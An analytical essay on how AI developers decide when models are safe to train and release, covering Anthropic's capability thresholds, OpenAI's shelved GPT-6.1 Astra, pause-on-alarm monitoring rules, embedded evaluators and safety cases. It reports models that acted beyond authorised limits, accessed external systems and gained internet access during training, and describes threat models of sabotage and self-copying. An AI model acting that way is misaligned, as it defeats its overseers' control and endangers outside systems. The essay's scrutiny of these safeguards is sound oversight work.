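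In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 after judging that it had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

A model below the threshold may still help an attacker considerably. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace one of the world's leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. It must supply that expertise from design through to use, for a weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. If the team still needs to recruit such a specialist for the last step, the model hasn't crossed the threshold, even if it saved the team two years on the earlier steps.

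Anthropic's policy partly allows for this. Its lower threshold concerns existing weapons and people with basic technical training, and the company plans to maintain the ASL-3 protections for models at that level. If a model stays below the higher threshold, that only means Anthropic doesn't have to extend those protections to a wider range of uses.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for AI research, which then meant being able to fully automate entry-level research work. But it also reported that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its rules required a case about such risks only for models over the threshold. That is a reasonable response to a borderline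 case, but it also suggests that the determination mattered less than its official role implied.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. It has since revised the definition of a threshold three times, in April, May and July 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough that overall progress continues at the same rate. Anthropic's reasoning was that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue.

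That is a reasonable account of the company's concern, but it also means that a model could be doing most of the work in AI research without crossing the line, if human researchers were running out of ideas fast enough. Vars observed that the protection a standard of proof gives depends on how the law defines "dangerous". A legislature at least has to change that definition in public and for everyone. Anthropic also publishes its changes, but it makes them itself, as its own models get closer to the line.

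### Shortfall found, so the company withholds

The simplest cases are those in which tests find a problem. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the release after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still named the model as an example of one the company holds back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

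The finding about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's behavior rather than its abilities. The CB-2 decision depended on a lack of ability, but Astra presumably had many useful abilities, and OpenAI had evidence that it would sometimes use them without permission. Nobody needed a burden of proof to decide what to do, just as a court doesn't need one when a patient has just attacked a nurse.

The burden of proof will matter when OpenAI wants to release the model, or a corrected version of it. If the company retrains a model until it passes the tests it failed, that pass is weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt, because the training may have fixed only the behaviour the tests measured. The English prisoners' anger courses had the same weakness. OpenAI would need new tests that had not been used in the retraining.

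### Danger before public release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticizes many companies' safety policies for concentrating on testing before public release. A powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company, even if it is never released. This differs from industries such as car manufacturing, where testing before sale is standard and the product mainly endangers the people who buy and use it.

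METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before its public release. Someone could steal the weights. An employee could misuse the model, possibly a version without the public version's restrictions. Or the model could pursue goals its developers didn't intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, and might do so during training. A test just before public release comes too late for any of these. METR adds that training is harder to undo than release. A company can end the risk from outside users by withdrawing a model from its online service, but someone can still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

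An unreleased OpenAI model caused trouble in 2026 by accessing external systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government website among the targets of OpenAI's agents.

The decision to continue training therefore needs its own rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for the company's latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it collected more evidence that its models behave as intended.

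The same announcement says that if the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes stopping the default and sets a high standard of proof for continuing. The rule is sensible because a needless pause delays work by some hours, while a model that has escaped may be difficult to recover. It is also stricter than anything OpenAI has published about public release. However, it only applies if the system raises an alarm. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of that used by the activity being monitored.

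Another stop came the next month, after a model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to get limited access to the internet on 20 September. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

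These stages resemble the day visits and supervised hostels used in a patient's conditional release. At each stage the company gives the model a little more access and uses what it learns to make the next decision. The comparison is imperfect because a patient regains at each stage something that custody took away, whereas a model in research may already be as capable as it will ever be. During research, the isolation of the computers protects people, and the September incident showed that this isolation can fail.

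Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report.

### The developer as judge in its own case

In *Foucha*, the state wanted to keep holding Foucha, but doctors gave the evidence and a judge made the decision. An AI company itself sets the thresholds, designs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to sell the product. Its leaders also lose money if the company decides not to sell.

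A developer can also adjust its safeguards to suit itself. On 14 May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only those working for states. The company had a decent reason for the change, since it was mainly worried about many people getting weapons advice. That was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. But an outside regulator might have examined more closely an exemption made a week before the company needed to meet the standard.

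Companies can reply that they have sometimes decided against their own interests. OpenAI says its new security rules have caused great cost and delay, and it gave up a planned release. These decisions are some evidence in the companies' favor, but outsiders mostly learn about a company's doubts when it acts on them. If its leaders wrongly dismissed a worry, outsiders might not find out until something went wrong, so they can't tell from a list of announced pauses how often this happens.

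Outside reviewers are a better answer. Anthropic's policy provides for them to read a nearly unredacted Risk Report and publish their opinion of it. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve them. But a review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out something important, or if the Trust asks for one. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may well appear after the decision. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and wants to move towards finishing reviews before the board considers the report.

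OpenAI has gone further in one respect by bringing evaluators inside the company. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training gave the models any incentive to subvert their developers' control, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether the models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

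These questions are well chosen. If no attempts were seen in internal use, the value of that null result would depend on whether anyone would have noticed one, which the question about detection addresses. Evidence about training incentives is useful because it doesn't come from watching the model behave, so a model that recognises tests can't spoil it in the same way.

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to admit evaluators with the same access as employees. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of organisations but argues that OpenAI's programme doesn't meet that promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, made the same point in an NPR story that appears on HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only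 two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that the assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo's terms are also better than the complaint suggests. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. These terms should make it hard for OpenAI to hide a bad result the assessors have found. They do less to help the assessors find one, and the quickest way to find a problem is often to talk to an employee who knows about it. OpenAI still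 makes the release decision after the assessors report.

OpenAI has also proposed a heavier burden on developers, including itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process.

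This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the developer has the evidence and the danger begins before release. But someone has to judge the safety case. OpenAI's account of its process mentions review by its internal safety group and oversight by a committee of its foundation's board. The committee is under less commercial pressure than the chief executive, but it is still part of the organisation.

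ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control", including the Hugging Face attack. A judge would be more independent than any of these reviewers, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the state normally has to prove its case.

OpenAI's most recent proposal, which InfoCom reported on 1 December, would apply to the whole industry. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed capability limit. For the first limit, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

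It also needs a way to tell when a model is about to pass one. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the improvement from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI has published the figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them. Until outsiders can check such figures, each company would in effect decide for itself when the duty to prove safety begins.
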